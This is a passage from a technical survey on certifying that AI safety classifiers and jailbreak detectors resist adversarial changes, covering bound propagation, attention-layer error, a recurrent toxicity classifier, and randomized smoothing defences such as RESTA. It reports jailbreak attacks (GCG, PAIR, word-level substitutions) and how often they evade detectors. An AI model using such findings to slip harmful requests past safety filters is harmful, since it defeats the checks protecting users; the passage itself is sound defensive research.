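A Lipschitz constant reduces a whole network to one number, which has to cover the worst direction at every layer. Defenders can instead track the set of activations an attacker can reach. They start from a set that contains every allowed embedding, compute a set that contains everything the first layer can produce from it, and continue up to the layer that feeds the safety head. If every point in the final set scores above the threshold, no allowed change can remove the flag. Kezins and colleagues needed only the last step, because they drew their boxes around activations that had already passed through the network.

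The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so each step encloses the exact set in a simpler shape. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the enclosure is sound as long as it contains every true output of the operation. The shape determines how loose the enclosure is and how much computation it takes.

### One step with intervals

Interval bound propagation uses the simplest shape, a box with one interval for each coordinate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5. The next layer computes

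y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1

z = max(0, y₂)

and the head flags the request if s = y₁ − z − 1.2 is above zero. The third line is a ReLU, a common nonlinear step in feed-forward blocks. Without an attack, the score is 1.8. The intervals follow in four steps.

1. The attacker can reach x₁ between 1.5 and 2.5, and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. Adding the endpoints puts y₁ between 2 and 4. The lowest y₂ combines the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, so y₂ lies between −1 and 1.
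3. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so z lies between 0 and 1.
4. The lowest score combines the lowest y₁ with the highest z, which gives 2 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The highest is 2.8.

The interval includes negative scores, so the method can't certify the request, even though the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.8. The negative scores appear because the calculation paired y₁ = 2, which requires x₁ = 1.5, with z = 1, which requires x₁ = 2.5, and no single input can satisfy both.

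### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependences by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the inputs. The best-known version, CROWN, starts from the final score and substitutes backwards. In the example, the ReLU never rises above the straight line (y₂ + 1)/2 when y₂ is between −1 and 1. Substituting this line for z gives

s ≥ y₁ − (y₂ + 1)/2 − 1.2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.2

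The right-hand side is at least 0.3 for every allowed input, which certifies the request. The remaining error of 0.5 comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU.

A zonotope is a set in which every coordinate is a linear expression in shared noise symbols, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes. With e₁ and e₂ each between −1 and 1, the example starts from x₁ = 2 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₂. Then y₁ = 3 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and y₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, with no loss of precision. The ReLU requires a new symbol, e₃, for the approximation error:

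z = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The score becomes 1.55 + 0.25e₁ + 0.75e₂ − 0.25e₃, whose minimum is again 0.3. In a deep network nearly every nonlinear step adds symbols, so implementations merge some of them to save memory, which loosens the bound.

### Why the error grows across attention layers

An attention score is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, and an attacker who changes the prompt can change both factors, whereas a ReLU has only one uncertain input. Suppose a query coordinate q can move by a in either direction and a key coordinate k by b. Any linear upper bound on the product qk must exceed the true product at the centre of this box by at least ab. At two opposite corners of the box, the product exceeds its linear approximation around the centre by ab. A linear bound that holds at both corners must therefore exceed that approximation by at least ab at the centre,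 where the approximation equals the product. Each attention score in a GPT-2 head is a sum of 64 such products.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that two different planes fit tightly above the product, and that earlier work always used the same one. Their method searches for the best mixture of the two planes for each product. This tightens the bound on one side of the box or the other, but every mixture still has the full gap of ab at the centre.

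If one layer's bounds are twice as wide as they should be, both a and b double in the next layer and the gap quadruples. At small radii, the gaps are negligible compared with the linear effect of the perturbation. Beyond some radius, they become much larger than that effect, and a few more layers make the bounds useless. Attention also mixes positions, so an overestimate at one token spreads to every later token.

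Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that any method that bounds one operation at a time has some unavoidable error. Each operation's worst case may require a different perturbation, but the attacker can choose only one. For example, suppose a network adds up the squares of the 768 coordinates of a perturbation of length ρ. The sum is at most ρ², but any single square can reach ρ², so bounding the squares separately gives 768ρ². Layer normalization computes a similar sum to find a vector's variance, for which Ataei finds an overestimate by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small.

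Ataei also measured the effect across a whole block of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. The experiment perturbed one token, subtracted the linear part of the resulting change and bounded the remainder, as read by one attention head in the next block. The theory predicted that separate bounds would overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times looser than predicted. The linear part isn't overestimated in this way, so when the perturbation is small enough, the bound on the total change is loose by much less than these factors.

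*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds the softmax-weighted average when the verifier knows only an interval for each score and a fixed value for each token. The average is lowest when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its interval, and once the verifier sorts the K tokens by value, it needs to check only K + 1 combinations. No method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter bound, so improving it requires information about how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

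### How large a transformer this can verify

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed the first such method for transformers, using linear bounds. A year later, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* introduced a type of zonotope that certified radii 28 times larger on average. It also certified classifiers against attackers who could replace every word of a long text with a synonym. Most of this work concerns encoders, which classify a text instead of continuing it. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extended set propagation to the decoder architecture of chat models, but only for a single layer.

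Recent methods gain most in deeper networks, where loose bounds are most harmful. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, as do Liu and colleagues, whose models are the largest in these studies. Liu and colleagues verified sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and activations of 512 numbers, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed language encoder with four layers. Their certified radii were similar to those of Shi and colleagues' method with one layer and up to 3.6 times larger with six.

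These tests were easier than certifying a model against jailbreaks would be. The attacker could change the embedding of only one word, and the absolute changes to its coordinates could add up to at most ε, which is a stricter limit than a Euclidean distance of ε. The six-layer models also used a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a step that can strongly amplify changes to small activations. A Llama-type chat model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and a jailbreak may change every word.

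Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report certified rates at fixed radii for small image classifiers with attention. One model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 16 image patches as tokens. CROWN certified 20.3% of its correctly classified images against changes of up to 0.03 to every pixel, and the exact softmax calculation raised this to 77.8%. Another model had a complete transformer block and classified ten types of clothing. Its certified rate at radius 0.02 rose only from 5.6% to 14.0%.

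The new method certified fewer cases as inputs grew longer. On synthetic attention problems at radius 0.02, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Some of this decline reflected a real loss of robustness, because the average margin remaining after the best attack also fell, from about 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.07 with 32. But the certified lower bound with 32 tokens was −0.47, far below the margin that any attack reached.

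### Certifying one attention head

Ataei studied a smaller problem, a single attention head with fixed weights. Each token the head reads can vary within a given set, and the certificate bounds the head's output along one chosen direction, such as the weight vector of a linear probe.

How hard it is to find the worst case depends on whether the query can change. When the query and a key both vary in boxes, the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens. The attacker has to pick a corner of each box to maximize the product of query and key, and this can encode the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. If the score can vary by a moderate amount (a range of 1.12 to 2), no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5% of the output's range unless P = NP.

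With a fixed query, the worst case is efficiently computable to any desired accuracy. Let s_j be the score of token j and h_j its value along the chosen direction. The head's output is

Σ e^(s_j) h_j / Σ e^(s_j)

This weighted average exceeds λ exactly when Σ e^(s_j)(h_j − λ) is positive. Each term depends on only one token, so an algorithm can maximize the terms separately and then search for the largest λ that the output can reach. The method also finds the tokens that produce the worst case, so it gives both an exact certificate and an optimal attack. If the attacker must choose each token from a list, such as a list of synonyms, the problem can be solved efficiently even when the query varies.

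In a chat model, the last tokens of the prompt are often fixed markers that the developer adds. The attacker can't change their embeddings, so the query at the last position is fixed in the first layer. But that layer's attention brings in information from the user's text, so the query varies from the second layer on.

For a varying query, Ataei constructs a relaxation that treats the attention weights and the token changes jointly. The relaxation is a conic program, a convex optimization problem that standard solvers can handle. For small radii, its error is at most a constant times the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts this bound to a quarter. The distance the output can move only halves, so the error also shrinks relative to that distance.

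Ataei tested this on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five prompts. Each token that a head read could move by a given percentage of its length. For heads that read five tokens, the table shows each bound's median error as a percentage of the range over which the head's output can move.

| Query | Allowed change per token | Intervals | CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 0.39% |
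| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Interval bounds were vacuous throughout. Tuning CROWN's linear bounds with up to 500 optimization steps hardly changed the result, as the theory of separate bounds predicts.

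The certificate covers only one head. The perturbations apply to the normalized vectors that the head reads, and Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work. One bound is also slow to compute. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13, whereas CROWN took about 0.02 seconds for 5. A sparser version should scale better with the number of tokens, but its accuracy is untested.

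### A recurrent classifier with bounded intervals

A safety classifier doesn't need attention. Thapliyal (October 2026) certified a small linear state-space model, which reads one embedding u_t at a time and updates a state x_t of eight numbers:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t

After the last token, the classifier computes a score from the state and the last embedding. It labels the text toxic if the score is above zero. The attacker may change each coordinate of every embedding by up to δ.

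The half-widths w_t of the intervals around the state follow the rule

w_t = |A| w_{t−1} + δ|B|1

where |A| and |B| contain the absolute values of the entries of A and B, and 1 is a vector of ones. The norm ‖A‖∞ is the largest row sum of |A|. If it is below 1, each step shrinks the old uncertainty before adding the new, and no half-width can exceed

δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞)

however long the text is. With ‖B‖∞ = 1, for example, the limit is 10δ if ‖A‖∞ is 0.9 and 100δ if it is 0.99.

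Thapliyal trained one classifier with a penalty whenever ‖A‖∞ exceeded 1, which ended with a norm of 0.999, and another without the penalty, which ended at 1.091. This small difference compounds over 64 tokens, the maximum text length in the experiment. Summing the uncertainty added at each step gives a bound on the half-width of about 62δ‖B‖∞ for the constrained classifier and 2,900δ‖B‖∞ for the other. The constrained classifier's bound is still far below its steady-state limit of 1,000δ‖B‖∞, so by these bounds its advantage at this length comes from avoiding exponential growth.

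The training data were 10,000 online comments, and the test used 600 others. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that each classifier certified.

| Radius δ | All comments, constrained | All comments, unconstrained | Toxic only, constrained | Toxic only, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% | 58.8% | 24.2% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% | 44.1% | 9.1% |
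| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% | 23.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% | 5.9% | 0% |

The toxic comments matter most here, since an attacker wants harmful text to pass as harmless. Their percentages are consistent with only 33 or 34 being correctly classified, so the 11.8% at radius 0.001 would be four comments. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the certified share with the constraint is 68% in one passage but 59.2% in the table.

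### What a larger margin would buy

The classifier certifies a comment when its score is further from zero than the half-width of the score's interval. On correctly classified toxic comments, the average score was only 0.14. At radius 0.001, the half-width for most comments was about as large, at 0.11 to 0.18. Thapliyal therefore considers the small margins, rather than the loose intervals, the main obstacle to certification.

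The half-width is proportional to δ, so doubling every score without making the classifier more sensitive has the same effect as halving δ. The table's results for smaller radii therefore show what larger margins would achieve. At radius 0.001, doubling the margins would raise the constrained classifier's certified share from 25.7% to 36.9%, the figure for 0.0005. Margins ten times as large would raise it to 59.2%.

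By the same calculation, doubling every margin without the constraint would certify 9.7% at radius 0.001, and multiplying every margin by five would certify 31.0%. The constraint achieved 25.7%, so it helped about as much as quadrupling every margin would have.

### Where boxes fail but certification does not

Thapliyal overstates the condition ‖A‖∞ < 1 by describing it as the exact threshold between classifiers that can and cannot be certified. The matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has a largest row sum of 1.5, but if each step adds uncertainty of δ to both coordinates, the half-widths still settle at 6δ and 2δ.

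The boxes can grow without limit even when the true set of states stays bounded. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which every step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. A rotated box doesn't fit into an upright box of the same size, so the enclosing box grows by 20% per step. If each input can vary by ε, the half-width after 64 steps is about 290,000ε, although the state can never be more than 4.7ε from zero. This problem doesn't arise if the matrix applied at each step is diagonal or has no negative entries, but it can otherwise.

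A linear classifier can be certified without the boxes. Its final score is a weighted sum of all the embedding coordinates, so the radius is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This radius is exact whatever the norm of A, and computing the weights takes one matrix multiplication per token. Thapliyal's unconstrained classifier might certify more comments this way, and the benefit of the constraint would then be smaller than it appears in the table.

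Xie and Alanwar extended interval certificates to nonlinear recurrent models with two layers, including small versions of Mamba. Their best result came from a film-review classifier trained with the certificate in its loss. The classifier reached 83.7% accuracy, and the certificate covered 72.2% of reviews against synonym substitutions, no matter how many times a passage of other text appeared before the review. A separate safety filter could start from such a classifier. But after 4,096 neutral words, this model retained no detectable trace of the review. A filter with the same weakness would miss a harmful request followed by a long harmless text.

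### From the toy model to the jailbreak detector

Thapliyal's proof covers only the toy classifier. The jailbreak detector, which reads the embeddings of a Mamba model, has two recurrent layers and a normalization step that makes it nonlinear. Thapliyal says the proof does not apply to this detector and tests the detector with attacks instead.

| Attacker's access | Budget | Direct requests that evaded detection |
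|---|---|---|
| Weights, changing embeddings | Total Euclidean change of 0.5, 100 steps | 0 of 20 |
| Scores only, changing words | 10 steps | 93% of 30 |
| Weights, changing words | 10 steps | 100% of 30 |

The embedding attack lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675. Either a total change of 0.5 to the embeddings is tiny compared with the effect of replacing a few words, or the search was weak. The detector's resistance to this attack is therefore little evidence that it would resist text attacks. Neither word-level attack succeeded on requests wrapped in a standard jailbreak template, which Thapliyal attributes to the harmful signal being spread over more positions.

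The detector's margins also depend on its default threshold, which flags too much, including 55.7% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects. Raising the threshold by 2.46 cut this to 1.0% and still caught 99.0% of harmful prompts, but it also reduces every harmful prompt's margin by 2.46. The direct requests in the embedding attack had an average margin of about 3.7 at the default threshold.

A linear probe on the prompt's average embedding did better than the detector, with an AUROC of 1.0 on all three sets of harmful requests, compared with 0.993, 0.981 and 0.947. The probe also has an exact certified radius for a prompt of any length. If the attacker changes every embedding coordinate by at most δ, each coordinate of the average also changes by at most δ, so the formula for linear heads applies. This contradicts Thapliyal's argument that the recurrent design is still worthwhile because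 no probe can offer a formal certificate.

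## Randomized smoothing of embeddings and features

Lipschitz constants and reachable sets require the defender to bound every layer's behavior, and the resulting bounds are vacuous for a 32-layer chat model. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis because it needs only the most frequent decision over many noisy copies of an input. If random noise rarely changes the decision, a small enough adversarial change cannot change the majority decision, regardless of how the network computes it.

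### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier and x its input, for example the embeddings of a prompt written as one long vector. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often when the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. Suppose that under this noise f returns the top class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its decision under every change to x that is shorter than

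R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A safety head has only two classes, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 1, a prompt that the head flags in 99% of noisy runs has a certified radius of 2.33.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the observed probability.

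1. An edit δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the behaviour of f on one limits its behaviour on the other.
2. Among all classifiers that flag a share p_A of the old cloud, the worst one flags as little as possible of the new cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, it answers "benign" wherever the new cloud is densest relative to the old. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this relative density rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
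3. This classifier flags a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud. The share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof depends on the network only through p_A, so the theorem holds for any architecture, including those with attention layers that have no finite Lipschitz constant, and for models that sample their answers at random. The theorem is also tight, meaning that a defender who knows only p_A and p_B cannot prove a larger radius, because the base model might be the worst-case classifier.

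Later work, which Cohen and colleagues cite, gives the equivalent result that Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The smoothing radius is thus also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but the defender sets the constant by choosing σ and doesn't have to compute it. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model g, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys the original model has no guarantee.

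### What smoothing does with a margin

For a linear safety head, smoothing returns the margin itself. Let the weights have length 1 and let the activation have margin m. Gaussian noise on the activation changes the score by σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. The head flags a noisy copy whenever m + σZ is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(m/σ). The certified radius is then

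R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m

The noise level cancels out, so smoothing the running example at layer 20 gives a radius of 4, which the defender already knew from the margin.

Smoothing becomes useful when the noise enters at the embeddings and the head reads layer 20. As a rough guide, suppose the score is nearly linear in the embeddings over the range of the noise, with a gradient of length G. The score then fluctuates with standard deviation σG, the head flags a share Φ(m/(σG)) of the noisy copies, and

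R ≈ m/G

This has the same form as the Lipschitz radius m/L, but it replaces L, a product of worst-case bounds across layers, with G, the score's actual slope around this prompt. If G were 10, a margin of 4 would give a radius of about 0.4. With the same margin, a bound of 1.5 per layer over 20 layers gave a radius of 0.0012. The certificate doesn't need the score to be linear, because it uses only the measured share of noisy copies that were flagged.

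Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies both m and G by ten and leaves R unchanged, so rescaling cannot increase a smoothing certificate. As with the Lipschitz radius, margin training helps only if m grows faster than G.

### The sampling cap

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and note the most frequent class.
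2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count how often this class appears.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α. They set α to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The number of runs limits the radius that can be certified, even when every run agrees. If p_A were 0.9931, there would still be a 0.1% chance that 1,000 runs all agreed. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous runs therefore show only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931, so the radius can't exceed 2.46σ. For n runs at confidence 1 − α, the cap is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which grows very slowly with n. At 99.9% confidence, it is 1.50σ for 100 runs, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000.

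Suppose the defender smooths the running example at layer 20 with σ = 1 and 1,000 runs. With a margin of 4, the head flags 99.997% of noisy copies, so all the runs will probably agree, which gives a certificate of 2.46. Raising the margin to 8 makes agreement almost certain but leaves the certificate at 2.46. The table shows the effect of also raising the noise, assuming the observed share of flagged copies equals its expected value.

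| Noise σ | Cap with 1,000 runs | Certified radius, margin 4 | Certified radius, margin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The wider margin has its full effect only at σ = 4. A defender with a linear head would use the exact formula, but a deep network has no such formula, and the same cap applies to it. If a developer measures the same smoothed radius before and after margin training, both measurements may have reached the cap.

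### What the noise costs

More noise raises the cap but makes the model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of ImageNet images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. The researchers also had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because in high dimensions noisy copies hardly resemble clean inputs, and a model that has never seen them may misclassify them. A chat model would similarly have to handle noisy embeddings.

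The theorem compares two noise distributions with the same standard deviation σ, so σ can't vary freely between neighbouring inputs. But using one σ for the whole dataset is a poor compromise, because low noise can't certify large radii and high noise reduces accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) chooses σ for each input and reports gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

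Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 100,000 runs. A prediction without a radius takes far fewer runs. With 100 runs it took 0.15 seconds, but at 99.9% confidence the method abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 runs. An attacker can also provoke abstentions by moving an input close to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote is nearly tied. A safety filter would have to flag any input on which it abstains, so that such an attack could cause only false alarms.

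The certified radius is also small compared with the noise. A 100-token prompt has 409,600 embedding coordinates, so the noise has a typical length of √409,600 · σ = 640σ, while 1,000 runs can certify a radius of at most 2.46σ, about 260 times shorter. An edit of that length changes each coordinate by only 0.0038σ if it is spread evenly over the prompt, or by 0.038σ if it is spread evenly over a single token.

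Cohen and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for images than it seems. A high-resolution image tolerates more noise than a small one because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so their noise averages out. Longer prompts probably don't benefit in the same way, since additional tokens mostly add new content. If the tolerable σ stays the same and every token shifts equally, the certified shift per token is inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's length.

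### Certifying free-form answers with a judge

The theorem applies to classifiers, but a chat model writes text, so noisy runs would produce many differently worded answers and no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an output judge, a second model that labels each answer as harmful or harmless. Together, the model and the judge form a two-class classifier, to which the theorem applies. In other versions, the judge groups answers with the same meaning or matches them to a robot's list of commands.

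They tested LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, with Gemma 2 as the judge. They wanted to prevent attacks that change an image so that the model complies with a harmful request. They kept the request fixed and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image. With 100 runs per input, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 runs and half of the radius from 10,000. Certification took 2.8 seconds for 100 runs and about 38 seconds for 1,000, on four A100 GPUs. For one of the requests they show, most of the noisy runs gave harmful answers, so there was no safe decision to certify. They suggest that noise on text embeddings could work the same way, but they tested only images.

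What the theorem guarantees is that, for every image in the ball, the judge would label most answers harmless. Whether most answers really are harmless depends on the judge's errors. Let p be the share of harmless answers and q the share that the judge labels harmless. If the judge mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate ε, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

When q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5, p is at least as large as q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the radius computed from q is valid even if ε is unknown, as long as it is below 0.5.

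This conclusion fails if the judge makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless answer but misses 30% of harmful ones. If only 43% of the answers are harmless, the judge still labels 60% of all answers harmless, and the certificate wrongly indicates that most are safe. This is a realistic concern, since one of the judges Simko and colleagues used apparently often counted incoherent text as harmful.

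Correcting for the judge's error rate ε is also risky, because overestimating ε makes the radius too large. Suppose the judge labels 90% of answers harmless and errs 1% of the time. The true share of harmless answers is then 90.8%, which gives a radius of 1.33σ. A defender who assumes an error rate of 8% to be safe would compute a share of 97.6% and a radius of 1.98σ. Using q without correction avoids this mistake.

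Near the edge of the certified ball, almost half of the noisy runs may still produce harmful answers. As Seferis and colleagues point out, the smoothed system returns only a label, so a developer has to decide which answer the user sees. SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the majority group. Under this rule, an attacker succeeds within the ball only if the judge has mislabelled the returned answer.

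### RESTA: noise on the prompt's embeddings

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for discrete tokens, and it states its own guarantee in token edits. Embeddings are continuous, so a defender can add Gaussian noise to them directly.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a smoothing defence called RESTA. It makes ten noisy copies of the embeddings of the user's text and leaves the system prompt unchanged. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most frequent prediction is added to the answer. After 20 tokens the voting stops and the model continues from the original embeddings, on the reasoning that a model that has begun with a refusal usually goes on refusing.

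The table shows results for fixed collections of attack prompts. The random-search attack improves a prompt through random changes. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, and IFEval measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check. Arrows run from the undefended model's results to RESTA's.

| Model and attack | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
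|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 94% → 2% | 61.5% → 50.3% | 47% → 27.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 84.1% → 30.4% | 61.5% → 50.3% | 47% → 27.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, random search | 96% → 44% | 61.5% → 59.2% | 47% → 34.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | 69% → 0% | 51% → 48.9% | 38.3% → 36.8% |

SmoothLLM had much lower quality scores on Vicuna, at 27.8% and 24%, and stopped fewer PAIR attacks. But at RESTA's strongest setting, Vicuna followed checkable instructions little more than half as often as before. Less noise preserved more quality, and one setting lowered the IFEval score only to 44.4% but left 50% of the PAIR attacks successful. The attackers had prepared their prompts without knowing about the defence, so these results don't show how well RESTA would resist an adaptive attack.

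RESTA has no certificate, and its design makes one hard to add. Ten unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.003σ at 99.9% confidence. Each vote is on a single token, not on whether the answer is harmful. From the 21st generated token on, the model also reads the attacker's embeddings without noise.

The type of noise is another obstacle. For the GCG and PAIR results in the table, Hase and colleagues used noise that only lengthens or shortens each embedding. An edit in any other direction moves the embedding off the line that contains all its noisy copies. The noisy copies of the old and new embeddings then have no points in common, so the model's behaviour on one set implies nothing about its behaviour on the other.

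They also tested ordinary Gaussian noise, which fits the theorem. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.04 lowered the success rate of GCG from close to 94% to 0%. An embedding certificate might operate at roughly these noise levels. With σ = 0.04 and 1,000 unanimous runs, the certified radius would be 0.098. A 100-token prompt for Vicuna-13B has 512,000 embedding coordinates, so an edit at that radius, spread evenly, would change each one by 0.00014.

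### Combining discrete and continuous noise

An attacker who edits text replaces whole tokens, and each replacement may move an embedding a small or large distance. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes a certificate that accounts for both the number of changed tokens and the distance their embeddings move. The method selects random subsets of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. It also pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that an added suffix can be treated as replacing those tokens while the length stays fixed.

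In a made-up example, a defender keeps 10 random tokens of a 100-token prompt in which an attacker has changed five. The selection misses all five changes 58% of the time. If the certificate is based only on the number of changes, the defender must assume the worst about the other 42%. By also adding noise to the embeddings, the defender can limit the damage in those cases, provided the new tokens' embeddings are close to the old ones.

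Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider the related case of a safety filter that reads a text and an image together. The attacker may append up to d tokens and change the image by up to a distance ε. The defender replaces each appended token with a random one with probability 0.25 and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

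Separate certificates for the text and the image don't combine into a joint one, because each assumes that the attacker leaves the other input unchanged. If a permitted text change and a permitted image change each use up most of the filter's margin, together they can flip its decision. Delattre and colleagues therefore apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to both inputs at once. Because the image noise is continuous, finding the joint worst case for a given text change reduces to solving one equation in one unknown.

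Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, on image-text pairs that it considers unsafe only in combination. Among 100 pairs with at least one nontrivial certificate, the joint method certified an average image radius of 3.76 alongside one appended token, compared with 3.99 for image noise alone. Its average text budget was 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for text noise alone. When the attacker could change any token in the prompt, the joint method's average fell to 0.33 tokens. They explain that changing one or two words is often enough to switch the filter's verdict.

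These image radii are much larger than a majority vote would give. The filter flags a pair if the probability of an "unsafe" verdict under noise is above 0.0046%, a threshold that comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. For a general threshold τ, the image-only radius is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

For a majority vote, τ = 0.5 and the second term is zero. With τ = 0.0046%, the second term adds 3.91σ to every radius. If σ was 1, as other results in the paper suggest, the threshold accounts for 3.91 of the average image-only radius of 3.99.

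An attack within the certified budgets raised the share of noisy copies that the filter classified as safe to about 74%. That would have been enough to win a majority vote, but the attacker needed 99.995%. The low threshold for flagging makes evasion hard but causes more false alarms, since a harmless pair is flagged if even one in 20,000 of its noisy copies is classified as unsafe. It also requires many runs, because when the probability of an "unsafe" verdict is just above the threshold, a defender needs about 100,000 noisy copies for a 99% chance of seeing one. The full joint certificate took about 500 seconds per pair with 10,000 copies.

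### Feature-Space Smoothing

The methods described so far certify a final decision. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the internal representation and derives the decision from it. This is the form of smoothing closest to the margin argument.

| Method | Where the noise enters | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Output judge | Image | Most answers keep the judge's label |
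| RESTA | Prompt embeddings | Nothing |
| Discrete-continuous smoothing | Selection of tokens and their embeddings | A limited number of token changes with limited embedding displacement |
| Hybrid smoothing | Text tokens and image | The filter's "unsafe" verdict under joint changes |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | Image | A minimum similarity between the features before and after an attack |

Xia and colleagues work with vision encoders, networks that turn an image x into a feature vector f(x), which they scale to length 1. The smoothed encoder F averages the feature vectors of many noisy copies of the image. A score S between 0 and 1 measures how well the original encoder tolerates noise:

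S = ½(1 + average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x))

For every attacked image x′ within a distance ε of x, the theorem states that

cos(F(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. The proof rests on the same Lipschitz property as ordinary smoothing. It holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, and a cosine similarity becomes such a quantity after adding 1 and halving.

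The similarity stays at or above 0.5 for every attack up to the radius

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

For example, if σ is 0.5 and the average similarity under noise is 0.8, then S is 0.9 and the radius is 0.30. If S is 0.75 or less, the method certifies nothing at this level.

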